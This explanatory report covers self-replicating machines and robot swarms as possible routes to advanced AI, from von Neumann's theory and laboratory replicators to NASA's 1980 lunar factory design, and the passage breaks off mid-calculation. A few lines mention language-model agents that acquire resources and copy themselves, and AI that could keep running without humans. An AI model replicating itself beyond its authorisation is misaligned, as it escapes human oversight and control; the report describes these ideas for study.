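# Self-replicating robots and robot swarms as routes to advanced AI

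## What are the two scenarios, and how could either lead to advanced AI?

A self-replicating robot is a machine, or a set of machines, that makes a working copy of itself. A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that act on local information, with no central controller. Engineers have mostly studied both for purposes that have little to do with intelligence, such as cheap manufacturing or environmental sensing. They also come up in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence, because AI runs on physical machinery and both are ways to get much more of it.

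### A factory that builds a factory

A self-replicating industrial site might sit in a desert and have a quarry, a field of solar panels, a smelter, a machine shop and a fab, which is a factory for computer chips. Robots would do all the work. They would dig up ore and sand, refine them, cut parts, and assemble the parts into solar panels, machine tools and more robots. Once there were enough spare machines, some of them would build a second site next door that could do everything the first can, and both sites would then build more. The original set of machines is called the seed. A real site would probably also need imported parts, which are components it cannot make, perhaps lenses or bearings. Its closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies for itself.

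Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supposed in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that a small seed colony launched to an asteroid could live off local material and energy and grow to almost any size. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, treats a whole industrial economy as the replicator in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Automated mines supply automated steelworks, which supply the plants that make robots, so the economy can copy itself even though no single building does. Binder estimates from US industrial statistics that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. Forethought, a research organisation, calls accelerating growth of this kind an industrial explosion.

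Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots build other robots were science fiction. That is true at least of factories where robots do all the work, from ore to finished machine.

### A cloud of small computers

In the swarm scenario, someone scatters ten million sensor-computers, each a few millimetres across or less, over a hillside. Each unit, called a mote, has its own power supply, a way to signal its neighbours, and a processor far weaker than a phone's. It works on only part of a problem and exchanges results with nearby motes. The hope is that the swarm as a whole can compute something that no single mote could.

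The units may also move. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes simulations at the Xerox PARC laboratory in which robot modules formed branching structures and grew around objects. The modules followed local rules, with no high-level controller directing their movement.

Robot swarms usually do not replicate themselves. In most of the designs that Freitas and Merkle survey, the modules can rearrange themselves but cannot make new modules from simpler parts. Ten million motes would therefore come from an ordinary fab, and mass production would make them cheap.

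### Software that copies itself, and groups of software agents

Both scenarios share their names with ideas in software. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post that a researcher at the evaluation group ARC Evals wrote in a personal capacity, discusses language-model agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. Such an agent copies itself by sending files to another computer and starting them there. This can be very fast, but it doesn't produce any new computers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, connects software copying to physical replication in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She writes that AIs could at first multiply by running more copies on the same hardware, but would eventually run out of those efficiency gains and need more physical infrastructure.

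People also speak of "swarms" of AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a model with tools, such as memory and a web browser, that let it pursue goals with little supervision. A thousand agents working together may behave somewhat like a robot swarm, but each typically uses a large model in a data centre, whereas a swarm robot is limited to the processor it carries.

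### Origins

People have speculated about machines that make other machines for about four centuries, according to Gershenson and Čejková. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were developing by something like natural selection and might one day replace people. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself. Moravec later predicted that machines that had to see and move in the physical world would progress through the abilities of reptiles, mammals and primates and reason like humans in the 2030s. The idea of swarms is more recent. In 1993 J. Storrs Hall proposed "utility fog", a material made of robots a tenth of a millimetre across, and later that decade Kristofer Pister and colleagues at Berkeley proposed "smart dust",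 made of devices of about a cubic millimetre. Neither proposal was a plan for building a mind, since Hall wanted a material that could change shape and Pister wanted a way to take measurements.

### What counts as advanced AI

Advanced AI here means systems that do most human cognitive work, and systems that go beyond it. The nearest established term is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several competing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Expert surveys often define AGI as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter definition requires a system to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

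The word "cognitive" matters because most professions include some physical work. If advanced AI also had to do physical work such as bricklaying, capable robots would be part of its definition, and whether robots could lead to it would be partly a question about what the term means.

Even with that settled, it is hard to say which systems qualify. In a January 2026 post, Cotra disagreed with the commentator Dean Ball, who had called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI. In August 2026, when newer models were available, Binder still thought that current systems were not close, and mentioned that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

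Cotra prefers to forecast what she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems together with the chips, power plants and robots they would need to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. This is a much later milestone than advanced AI. An AI that did all the world's cognitive work while people still repaired its power lines would count as advanced but not self-sufficient.

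### Doubling time

Growth by copying is exponential because the more machines there are, the more they add each year. The doubling time is how long a stock of robots, factories or output takes to double in size. If a stock of N robots doubles every T years, it grows to N × 2^(t/T) after t years.

If a population of 1,000 robots doubled every year, there would be 2,000 after one year, 32,000 after five, and 1,000 × 2^10 = 1,024,000 after ten. After another ten years, there would be over a billion. The time needed to reach a million is proportional to the doubling time, so it would take about five years if the population doubled every six months and twenty if it doubled every two years.

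The calculation leaves out wear. If each robot still builds one robot a year, but half of those that existed at the start of the year break down for good by its end, the total grows by 50% a year. At that rate, 1,000 robots become about 58,000 in ten years.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and yearly production had gone from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going. But he said a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wore out would not be economically viable, and he did not think anyone could predict when that problem would be solved.

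The two scenarios differ mainly in when the first practical robot will exist, and less in how quickly the number of robots grows after that. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion practical robots. Doubling every year from 1,000 robots would take about 17 to 20 years to reach the same range.

### FLOP, training and running

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computing work, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, so a machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

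AI systems use this work for training and inference. In training, developers show a model enormous numbers of examples and adjust its parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, until it performs well. The initial stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Inference is running the trained model, which happens each time someone uses it.

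For language models there is a handy approximation from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text, and running takes about 2. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Producing one token afterwards takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

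The training run therefore uses as much compute as producing 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an early figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the company would have produced 30 trillion in ten months. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* found that all of a model's answers over its life often take more compute than training it did.

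As of July 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary was Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A machine running at one petaFLOP per second would need about 16,000 years to complete it. The computing that goes into leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months or slightly more, which is much faster than Binder's yearly doubling of factories.

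### Four routes

The factory scenario could lead to advanced AI through extra chips and energy, through the experience the robots gather, or through evolution among the copies. The swarm scenario could do so by pooling the robots' computation.

Robots could lead to advanced AI most directly by producing chips and energy, because they would not need to contribute any ideas themselves. In Cotra's account, robots mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, put up buildings for the chips, and build power sources to run them. Developers can then train bigger models and run more copies for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that advances in capability over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, and more recently from letting models work longer on each problem. If better AI in turn runs the robots better, the process becomes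 a chip production feedback loop. In Binder's account, however, the robots multiply because AGI already exists to control them, which would make advanced AI the cause of the robot boom. Robots could lead to advanced AI in this way only if less capable AI were enough to get the factories going.

Working robots would record millions of experiences that are missing from the text language models learned from, such as what a gripper's sensors register as a wet glass begins to slip. Moravec described how this data might contribute to general intelligence. Engineers would distil it into thousands of small learned models of how everyday objects behave, a kind of common-sense physics. Together, these models would form a simulator in which later robots could practise quickly and safely. Eventually, reasoning programs without bodies would use the simulator to check their conclusions about the physical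 world.

Part of this has happened, although much of the progress has passed the other way, from AI research to robotics. Binder reports that robots have learned to fold laundry and assemble boxes from recordings of people operating machines by remote control, but that the general methods behind those robots came from work on language and vision. Data from robots clearly helps robots, but it is much less clear that AI needs it for cognitive work, given how far language models have got without it. The route also depends on having many robots, but the data would be the same whether robots or people built them.

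Natural selection requires copies that differ, pass on their differences, and fare better or worse because of them. Gershenson and Čejková separate "standard-replicators", which only build copies of themselves, from "evo-replicators", which also evolve by natural selection. A factory that works from an exact digital blueprint is a standard-replicator. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so this route is possible in principle, but that took a very long time, and robot generations are slow and expensive. Gershenson and Čejková list writing a program that keeps evolving greater complexity as an unsolved challenge, even though programs can go through generations far faster than factories. Moravec does expect Darwinian selection to ultimately govern machines, but his machines are already superintelligent by then, and selection mainly shapes their basic principles of conduct.

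Pooled computation covers two proposals. In the more modest one, the swarm acts as an ordinary computer and runs the same sort of AI model as a data centre. Its speed is at most the number of units multiplied by the speed of each, less whatever the units lose in waiting for one another's messages. Developers already spread training across several data centres, but each of those sites has many powerful chips with fast connections between them.

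The bolder proposal is that intelligence would arise from the interactions of the units, roughly as it arises from neurons. This proposal rests mostly on the analogy, and adding units does not by itself make intelligence more likely to arise. Moravec estimated in 1993 that ten trillion operations per second would be enough to emulate a human brain. A single modern AI chip is faster than that, but it does nothing intelligent without a trained model.

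The two scenarios could in principle merge. Cotra speculates that AI might run inside microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. A cloud of these machines would be both a replicator and a swarm. She places this at the end of a long period of development, after AI systems have taken science well past the human frontier.

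## Can a machine build a copy of itself?

Bacteria copy themselves, so self-replication breaks no law of physics. Von Neumann's work in the 1940s showed that a machine could in theory do the same. Since the 1950s engineers have built small devices that copy themselves in a limited sense, but none makes all of its own parts.

### Why it looked impossible

Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long stretches of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) contrasts this with a reason to doubt that machines can do the same. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to interpret it and carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and each generation should be simpler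 than the one before.

To make the question exact, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He asked whether a machine made of such parts could collect others and assemble them into an exact copy of itself.

The answer depends on what counts as a part. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann warned that parts able to do what a living thing does would leave nothing to explain, while a theorist starting from single atoms would get lost in the details of chemistry. He settled on about a dozen simple kinds of part. Listeners' notes from some earlier talks describe eight. Four handle signals, and the others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. His machine catches parts that bump into it and identifies them by testing them. For example, it can recognise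 a muscle by sending it a signal and checking whether it contracts.

### The construction

Von Neumann borrowed his main idea from Alan Turing, who had proved in the 1930s that a single computing machine can imitate any other if someone gives it a description of the other machine. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would build the thing in the description. His design has four components:

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from loose parts.
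- The copier, B, takes any description and duplicates it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right moments, attaches a description to the finished machine and cuts it loose.
- The description, φ(A + B + C), specifies how to build the constructor, the copier and the controller. Physically it is a long chain of girders, with a side girder at a link to mark a 1 and a bare link to mark a 0.

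The machine then copies itself in three steps:

1. C starts B, which turns the one description into three.
2. C starts A, which follows one of the descriptions and builds a new A + B + C, using up that description as it goes.
3. C attaches one of the two remaining descriptions to the new machine and releases it. The parent keeps the other.

One machine with a description has become two machines, each with its own description:

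(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

In the 1949 lectures, B makes only two descriptions, so the parent is left without one and cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that making a third solves this. Freitas and Merkle describe a version in which the parent starts with two sets of instructions, and note that one set is logically enough.

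The description does not have to contain a description of itself, because the machine can copy it. Imagine a workshop with a 500-page manual on how to build the workshop. A complete copy of the workshop needs a manual too. If the manual had to spell out its own contents, it would need more pages, and then further pages to spell those out, without end. In von Neumann's design, the workshop also has a photocopier. The manual explains how to build the workshop, including the photocopier, but not the manual. When the new workshop is ready, the photocopier copies the manual for it.

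The machine therefore uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, likewise explains that both uses are needed because the description cannot describe itself.

Von Neumann also addressed a second apparent circularity, that he had defined the controller in terms of a machine that includes it. He first defined A, B and C to work for any X, and then chose A + B + C as the X, so none of the definitions relies on itself.

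A machine could in principle reproduce without a description by inspecting its own body and building what it found. Von Neumann thought this would be harder than using a description. A machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is difficult to track which ones have already been inspected, whereas a description is a single chain that the machine can copy link by link. But according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of the field by Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that a simple abstract machine could reproduce by inspecting itself.

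### Copies that differ

The description can also include an extra machine, F, of any kind. A machine that carries φ(A + B + C + F) builds a copy of itself with an F attached. *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) uses the term "maker-replicator" for a self-replicating machine that can also manufacture other things. This is the kind that matters for an industrial explosion, because factories that produced only more factories would be useless.

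Von Neumann then asked what would happen if one element changed at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce. For example, the controller might start the copier at the wrong time. If the change is in the part of the description that specifies A, B or C, the machine builds a defective child that is usually sterile. But if it is in the part that specifies F, the child has a slightly different extra machine, F′, and reproduces normally, passing F′ on to its own children.

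This last case is a heritable mutation. Von Neumann included the capacity for such mutations in his definition of self-reproduction so that a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself, would not count. The physicist Freeman Dyson later explained that the design suits evolution because more complex descendants need only longer or different instructions, not new copying machinery.

With this construction, von Neumann also answered the original doubt. He concluded that machines below some minimum complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build their equals or superiors. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. The one design he worked out in detail was a pattern on a grid of squares rather than a floating machine. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its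 neighbours. One machine with its description takes up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran the design on a computer until 1995, and that version was simplified.

This proves that altered copies can go on reproducing. Whether they improve depends on their surroundings and on what the mutations do. Some evidence comes from Tierra, a software system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, in which short programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Faster copiers evolved, and so did parasites that had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours'. However, *More Recent Developments* reports that artificial systems of this kind tend to settle down after an initial burst of novelty.

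### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. His machine finds finished girders and muscles floating past. A real machine would have to make these parts or be sent them. How far a factory could get with its own materials is a separate question about closure.

Von Neumann also put off the problem of energy, perhaps intending to add a battery to the list of parts later. The floating machine moves, welds and cuts, but his description doesn't account for the forces involved. Freitas and Merkle note that nobody built it or even finished the design, partly because von Neumann died in 1957.

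The machine also does not maintain itself. Taylor and Dorin point out that it would be very susceptible to outside damage, and as the mutation cases show, a single broken element in the controller can be enough to end reproduction. Von Neumann had considered faults more generally. Computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it, which doesn't work when there are several errors at once. Organisms keep working despite many errors. He suspected that this requires parts independent enough to reorganise themselves and take over in an emergency, but he noticed that independent parts can also start working against one another.

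The proof shows that a self-replicating machine is logically possible, but it gives very little indication of how hard one would be to build.

### Machines that people have built

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made some of the earliest physical replicators out of wood in 1957. His simplest set has two kinds of block, A and B, which can hook together as either A-B or B-A. Loose blocks shaken in a narrow channel collide but never link. If the channel already contains a linked A-B pair, the blocks that knock against it tip into the right position and hook together as more A-B pairs. A B-A pair produces only B-A pairs. The original pair therefore passes on one bit of information, the order of its two blocks. The shaking supplies the energy, and the shapes of the blocks and the channel control how the blocks link. Penrose later built longer chains that copied themselves somewhat as DNA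 does.

A year later Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, used a model railway to demonstrate self-replication. Two kinds of car ran around an oval track with sidings. A cars carried instructions as electromechanical switching, and B cars could sense passing cars and change the points. Jacobson parked one A car and one B car on a siding as the seed. When a loose A and a loose B came round, the pair switched each onto the next siding to make a second train. In this version every A car already carried the instructions, so the train never had to copy them. The system had something like von Neumann's constructor and controller but no copier. Jacobson remarked that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, whereas his models were simple assemblies of complex parts.

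The best-known modern example comes from Cornell, where Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues built robots out of motorised cubes and published the first results in 2005. Each cube can swivel, so a stack can bend over like an arm. In the 2005 demonstration, a stack of four cubes built another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. The copy could do everything the original could, including build another copy, as long as people kept supplying cubes. Zyga (2007) describes a later sequence in which new cubes arrive from above and the robot assembles them into a copy of itself.

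At MIT, Amira Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2022) worked with voxels, small lattice blocks that carry power and data as well as weight. Their robots crawl over a structure and add blocks to it. The robots are made of similar modules, so a robot can in principle assemble more robots or a bigger one. The researchers also wrote planning software to determine when building another robot is worth the time. Neil Gershenfeld, a member of the team, said when the work came out that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

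A Columbia group described "robot metabolism" in 2025. Their module is a motorised bar with magnets at its ends, which can lengthen, shorten and crawl. The bars join into flat shapes and then into three-dimensional robots, which can add bars they find or get from other robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it rather like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The work mostly demonstrated growth and repair, but it bears on self-replication because machines that could reuse one another's parts would need fewer new ones.

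Xenobots are clumps of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim by beating tiny hairs. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells pushed the cells into piles, and that the larger piles developed into new swimming xenobots. The process died out after one or two generations, but lasted up to four when the xenobots had a C-shaped body found by a computer search. The parents only gathered the cells, which then stuck together and grew hairs on their own.

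Unlike all these machines, RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes components for copies of itself. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech part 3* estimates that it makes about half of its own parts. Since making parts is only about half the job, the article counts RepRap as roughly a quarter of a self-replicating machine. People supply the other parts, including the motors and electronics, and assemble the printer. A quarter is probably generous, because the estimate comes from an advocate of such machines and counts a plastic bracket as equal to a motor.

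The table ranks these machines roughly by the most complex part that each receives from outside.

| Machine | Most complex supplied part | What the machine does | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobots | Living cell | Gathers cells into new xenobots, for up to four generations | A dish full of loose cells |
| Cornell cubes | Cube with motor and electronics | Assembles a full copy | A feeder that delivers cubes to a known place |
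| MIT voxel robots | Motorised module | Assembles structures and, in principle, robots | Finished blocks and human help |
| Columbia bars | Motorised magnetic bar | Grows, repairs itself and improves | A supply of bars |
| RepRap | Control electronics | Prints about half of its parts | People to assemble it |
| Jacobson's railway | Car with switches and sensors | Assembles a second two-car train | Track, points and power |
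| Penrose's blocks | Shaped piece of wood | Makes loose blocks link in the same order | A channel and someone to shake it |

Freitas and Merkle mention LEGO robots that copied themselves in the laboratory without human control. They observe that devices which assemble themselves from a few simpler parts have proved remarkably easy to build, but large replicators that work are rare.

### How much of the work does the machine do?

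Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, offers two measures for comparing these machines. One, the degree of self-replication, reflects how simple the supplied parts are. It is the complexity of the whole system divided by the complexity of a part, and where parts vary he prefers to divide by the most complex one. A robot made of four identical cubes has a degree of 4 if its complexity is the sum of theirs. Chirikjian suggests that physical replicators so far might score in the tens or hundreds, and a bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, in the millions.

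This measure makes RepRap look less impressive than its share of printed parts suggests, because however many brackets it prints, it still has to be given a microprocessor, the most complex part it receives. But there is no agreed way to count complexity. Chirikjian lists the number of pieces, the energy needed to make them and the length of the program that produces them, and these could give quite different answers. Simply counting pieces also overrates xenobots. One made of 3,000 cells would score about 3,000, although it only pushes cells together.

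The other measure, parts entropy, concerns how disordered the parts are when the machine gets them. If a part could be in any of several arrangements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The difficulty of assembly is the entropy of the loose parts minus the entropy of the finished product. For N equally likely arrangements, the entropy is log₂ N.

A flat part that could be at any of 10,000 positions on a tray and any of 36 angles has 360,000 possible arrangements, or about 18.5 bits of entropy. If only one arrangement is correct in the finished machine, the robot has to remove all 18.5 bits by finding, turning and placing the part. If the part is square, four of the angles are equally good, so the robot has to remove two fewer bits. If a feeder always delivers the part to the same spot at the same angle, no entropy is left for the robot to remove.

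By this standard the Cornell robot's task was easy, because its cubes arrived in a known place. Jacobson's train had to handle slightly more disorder. If both types of car are equally common, the uncertainty about which will pass next is one bit per car. Penrose's channel removed most of the disorder in advance by keeping the blocks in a line and stopping them from passing one another. Von Neumann's imaginary machine, which picked parts out of a tank, would have had to handle much more disorder. Chirikjian recommends similar simplifications for practical designs, such as symmetrical parts and a bowl that a robot can push loose parts into.

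A factory that started with ore and sand would do well on both measures, but nobody has built one. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed a similar system, an "artificial living plant" that would copy itself from air, water and soil. He thought five to ten years and $50–70 million might be enough if all went well. Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, started work on an automatic assembly machine as a first step towards a self-reproducing workshop, but gave up in 1974.

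*The Next Evolution*, another of Taylor and Dorin's chapters, argues that nothing is truly self-reproducing, since every replicator depends on its environment, and that a machine can be simpler the more its environment does for it. Even a bacterium needs nutrients, so it would be unfair to dismiss the laboratory machines for needing help. Growth, however, depends on whether the environment can supply what a replicator needs fast enough. Sugar is plentiful, but Cornell cubes come from a workshop, so the robots can multiply only as fast as people make cubes. The experiments show that machines can do the final assembly of a copy under favourable conditions. They give almost no evidence about exponential growth, which would require the production of parts to grow as well.

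### Errors over many generations

Chirikjian gives the example of a mould that makes a casting, which is then used to make the next mould. Each round adds random flaws to those already there. He suggests using symmetry as a check. If a part should be symmetrical, a flaw will usually affect only one side, so the machine can detect the mismatch and correct it.

Von Neumann's design avoids much of this problem because the parent builds the child from the description rather than by copying its own body. A dent in one of the parent's girders does not appear in the child. The child still inherits errors made in copying the description, but these can be made rare. If a description has n symbols and each has a probability ε of being miscopied, the chance of a perfect copy is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million symbols and one error per million, that is about 37%. With one error per billion, it is 99.9%. Digital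 storage also makes it easy to compare a copy with the original.

Tools are harder to protect, because a worn lathe cuts slightly inaccurate parts for the next lathe even if the drawings are perfect. Chirikjian expects that accumulated manufacturing errors would almost always make the machines work worse, and he doesn't regard evolution as a goal for them. *More Recent Developments* also found that physical replicators were too slow and too dependent on special surroundings to show any significant evolution in practice.

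For some purposes, machines that gradually deteriorate might be good enough. Chirikjian thinks a system on the Moon or Mars that multiplied the original effort by 10 to 100 before it stopped working would be a tremendous success. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings. Turning a thousand robots into a billion takes twenty, and some machines would then be twenty copies removed from the originals. Over that many generations, the system would have to measure its tools against a reliable standard and replace those that had drifted.

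## How much of itself could a factory make?

A factory that grew without people would have to make the finished parts that the laboratory machines were given, along with the metals that go into them, the tools that shape them and the power that runs the tools. Nobody has come close to this full closure, and most designers of such factories planned to import the most difficult parts.

### What counts as closure

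Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has matter closure if it can carry out every step of turning raw material into a copy of itself. It has energy closure if it can generate enough power for that work, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside control. A factory with complete closure still takes in ore and sunlight, but it collects them itself.

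A factory may be unable to make some part, or it may make too few or make them too slowly. One lathe might take three years to cut all the shafts for a new factory, so the factory could not double in one year. The designer would then have to add more lathes, accept slower growth or use fewer shafts.

Designers usually give closure as a percentage of mass, because mass largely determines the cost of sending the parts a factory can't make, especially to the Moon. But a part can be vital however little it weighs. Suppose a 100-tonne factory contains 1,000 kinds of part and can make all but ten, which are chips weighing 100 kg in total. Its closure is 99.9% by mass and 99% by kind of part, yet it still can't produce a working copy by itself. To make the chips, it would need an extra plant with its own machines, chemicals and spares. It therefore helps to count kinds of part as well as mass, since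 each missing kind may require another production line.

Filling one gap often opens others, because the extra plant will contain parts that the factory can't make either. Freitas and Zachary give a condition for this process to end, which is that each part on the list must add, on average, less than one new part. If a designer starts with n kinds of part and each adds r new kinds, the full list has

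n + nr + nr² + … = n/(1 − r)

kinds. Starting from 100 kinds, that makes 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The list of machines needed to make a factory's machines has to end somewhere, since the world economy makes all of its own machines. But this doesn't show that a self-sufficient factory could be small enough to fit on a few rockets. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

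### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 NASA sponsored a study of automation in space at the University of Santa Clara in California. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the results, which include a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The seed would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Over its first year it would unfold into a disc 120 metres across and then begin to work as follows:

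1. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Paving robots melt some of the soil with focused sunlight to make a basalt floor.
2. The chemical sector separates the soil into minerals and uses hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements.
3. The fabrication sector casts these into parts and finishes them with lasers. A separate plant makes electronics.
4. The assembly sector puts the parts together, and mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disc.

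A computer at the centre coordinates the work, and a canopy of solar cells covers the whole site. The factory can grow outwards, build separate copies of itself or switch to making other products.

The team assumed its two main figures, 100 tonnes and a replication time of one year, rather than deriving them from the design. It chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much and partly because a former head of the agency had already mentioned the figure in public. The replication time was also a "strawman". The team then worked out what equipment the factory would need to produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a year, and got a total of 63 to 146 tonnes. Most of the uncertainty is in the chemical sector, which might weigh from 15 to 76 tonnes. The equipment masses add up to the total only without the electronics plant. The team described the design as a proof of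 principle and its numbers as crude estimates.

Energy closure is plausible but not certain. The disc has an area of about 11,300 square metres, and sunlight near the Earth delivers almost 1,400 watts per square metre. At 15% efficiency, which the team assumed for another of their designs, the canopy would produce around 2.3 megawatts with the Sun overhead, enough for the nominal demand of 1.7 megawatts. But the team's estimates of demand go up to 11.5 megawatts, nearly all for the chemical sector, and a canopy of that size could not supply that much.

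The team estimated that describing the factory and its site would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. Writing software that could run the factory without human help would be much harder. The team allowed for people on Earth operating the machines by remote control.

### Enough aluminium, but enough parts?

The study's most careful work on closure concerns chemical elements. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

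R = O/(E × I)

O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical sector recovers, which the team set at 0.93. The same soil can supply every element, so the element with the highest R determines how much the robots have to dig.

Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If aluminium were half of the factory's mass, R would be 0.5/(0.93 × 0.068), or about 8 kg of soil for each kilogram of factory. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. The NASA design avoids this by using aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

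The team cut the list to 18 elements and the highest R to 45 by leaving out exotic ones. At that ratio, a factory that made 100 tonnes of machinery a year would process 4,500 tonnes of soil. With the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, R rises to nearly 3,000, or about 300,000 tonnes of soil a year. But for both lists, the factory could obtain 90% of its mass from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram. The rest requires most of the digging, and the team suggested that importing it might be cheaper.

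A factory with plenty of aluminium may still be unable to make a ball bearing. An appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates that the seed has about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, averaging 100 grams each. The team picked four of the around 300 techniques that industry uses to make parts: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, drawing basalt into thread, and cutting with lasers.

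A casting robot would do most of the shaping. It would press a pattern into wet plaster, or carve the mould if it had no pattern, and a furnace would then fill the mould with molten aluminium. To make a million parts in a year, the robot would have to prepare a mould about every 30 seconds. The appendix schedules 10,000 rounds of casting at 52 minutes each, which fills the year and leaves no time for breakdowns. Setting the plaster takes 483 kg of water, and the Moon's soil contains so little hydrogen that getting enough would mean processing roughly 1,000 tonnes of soil. After that, the factory would have to recycle the water.

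The team would have needed a list of every part in the factory to prove that the four techniques were sufficient. They thought that compiling and checking one would take tens of thousands of hours, and did not attempt it. Instead they argued that the four techniques could produce the bolts, shafts, wires and other parts common to most machines. This argument is reasonable for ordinary parts, but a replicating factory is most likely to fail at making the unusual ones.

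On paper, then, the factory imports nothing after the seed except perhaps instructions. Freitas and Merkle confirm that the team's goal was 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. The 90–96% closure that the study also mentions comes from earlier work on space factories that would not replicate. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a crewed plant of this general type that would turn mostly lunar material into about 100,000 tonnes of solar power satellite a year. Unlike such a plant, a replicator has to make all of its own equipment as well as its product.

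The study's growth figures are in working years. Its table treats each one as two calendar years, probably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. If the number of factories doubled every working year after a year of setting up, there would be 512 in the tenth working year, 20 calendar years after landing, and they could produce 51,200 tonnes a year. The study also claims that after ten working years, output could reach a million tonnes a year, but this assumes that all the existing factories can work together on each new one without getting in each other's way.

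The team proposed to get there in stages. First, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Next, the robot would also assemble other products. After that, people would give it only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ore and soil. The best laboratory replicators have roughly completed the first stage. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) thought a factory able to do all this might not be feasible for a long time.

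### When 4% is missing

Suppose that a 100-tonne factory makes 96% of its own mass, the top of the range for the non-replicating designs, and doubles every year. After ten doublings it has a mass of 100 × 2^10 = 102,400 tonnes. It has added 102,300 tonnes, and 4% of that, or 4,092 tonnes, has come from outside. For a factory with starting mass M and closure c, total imports after n doublings are

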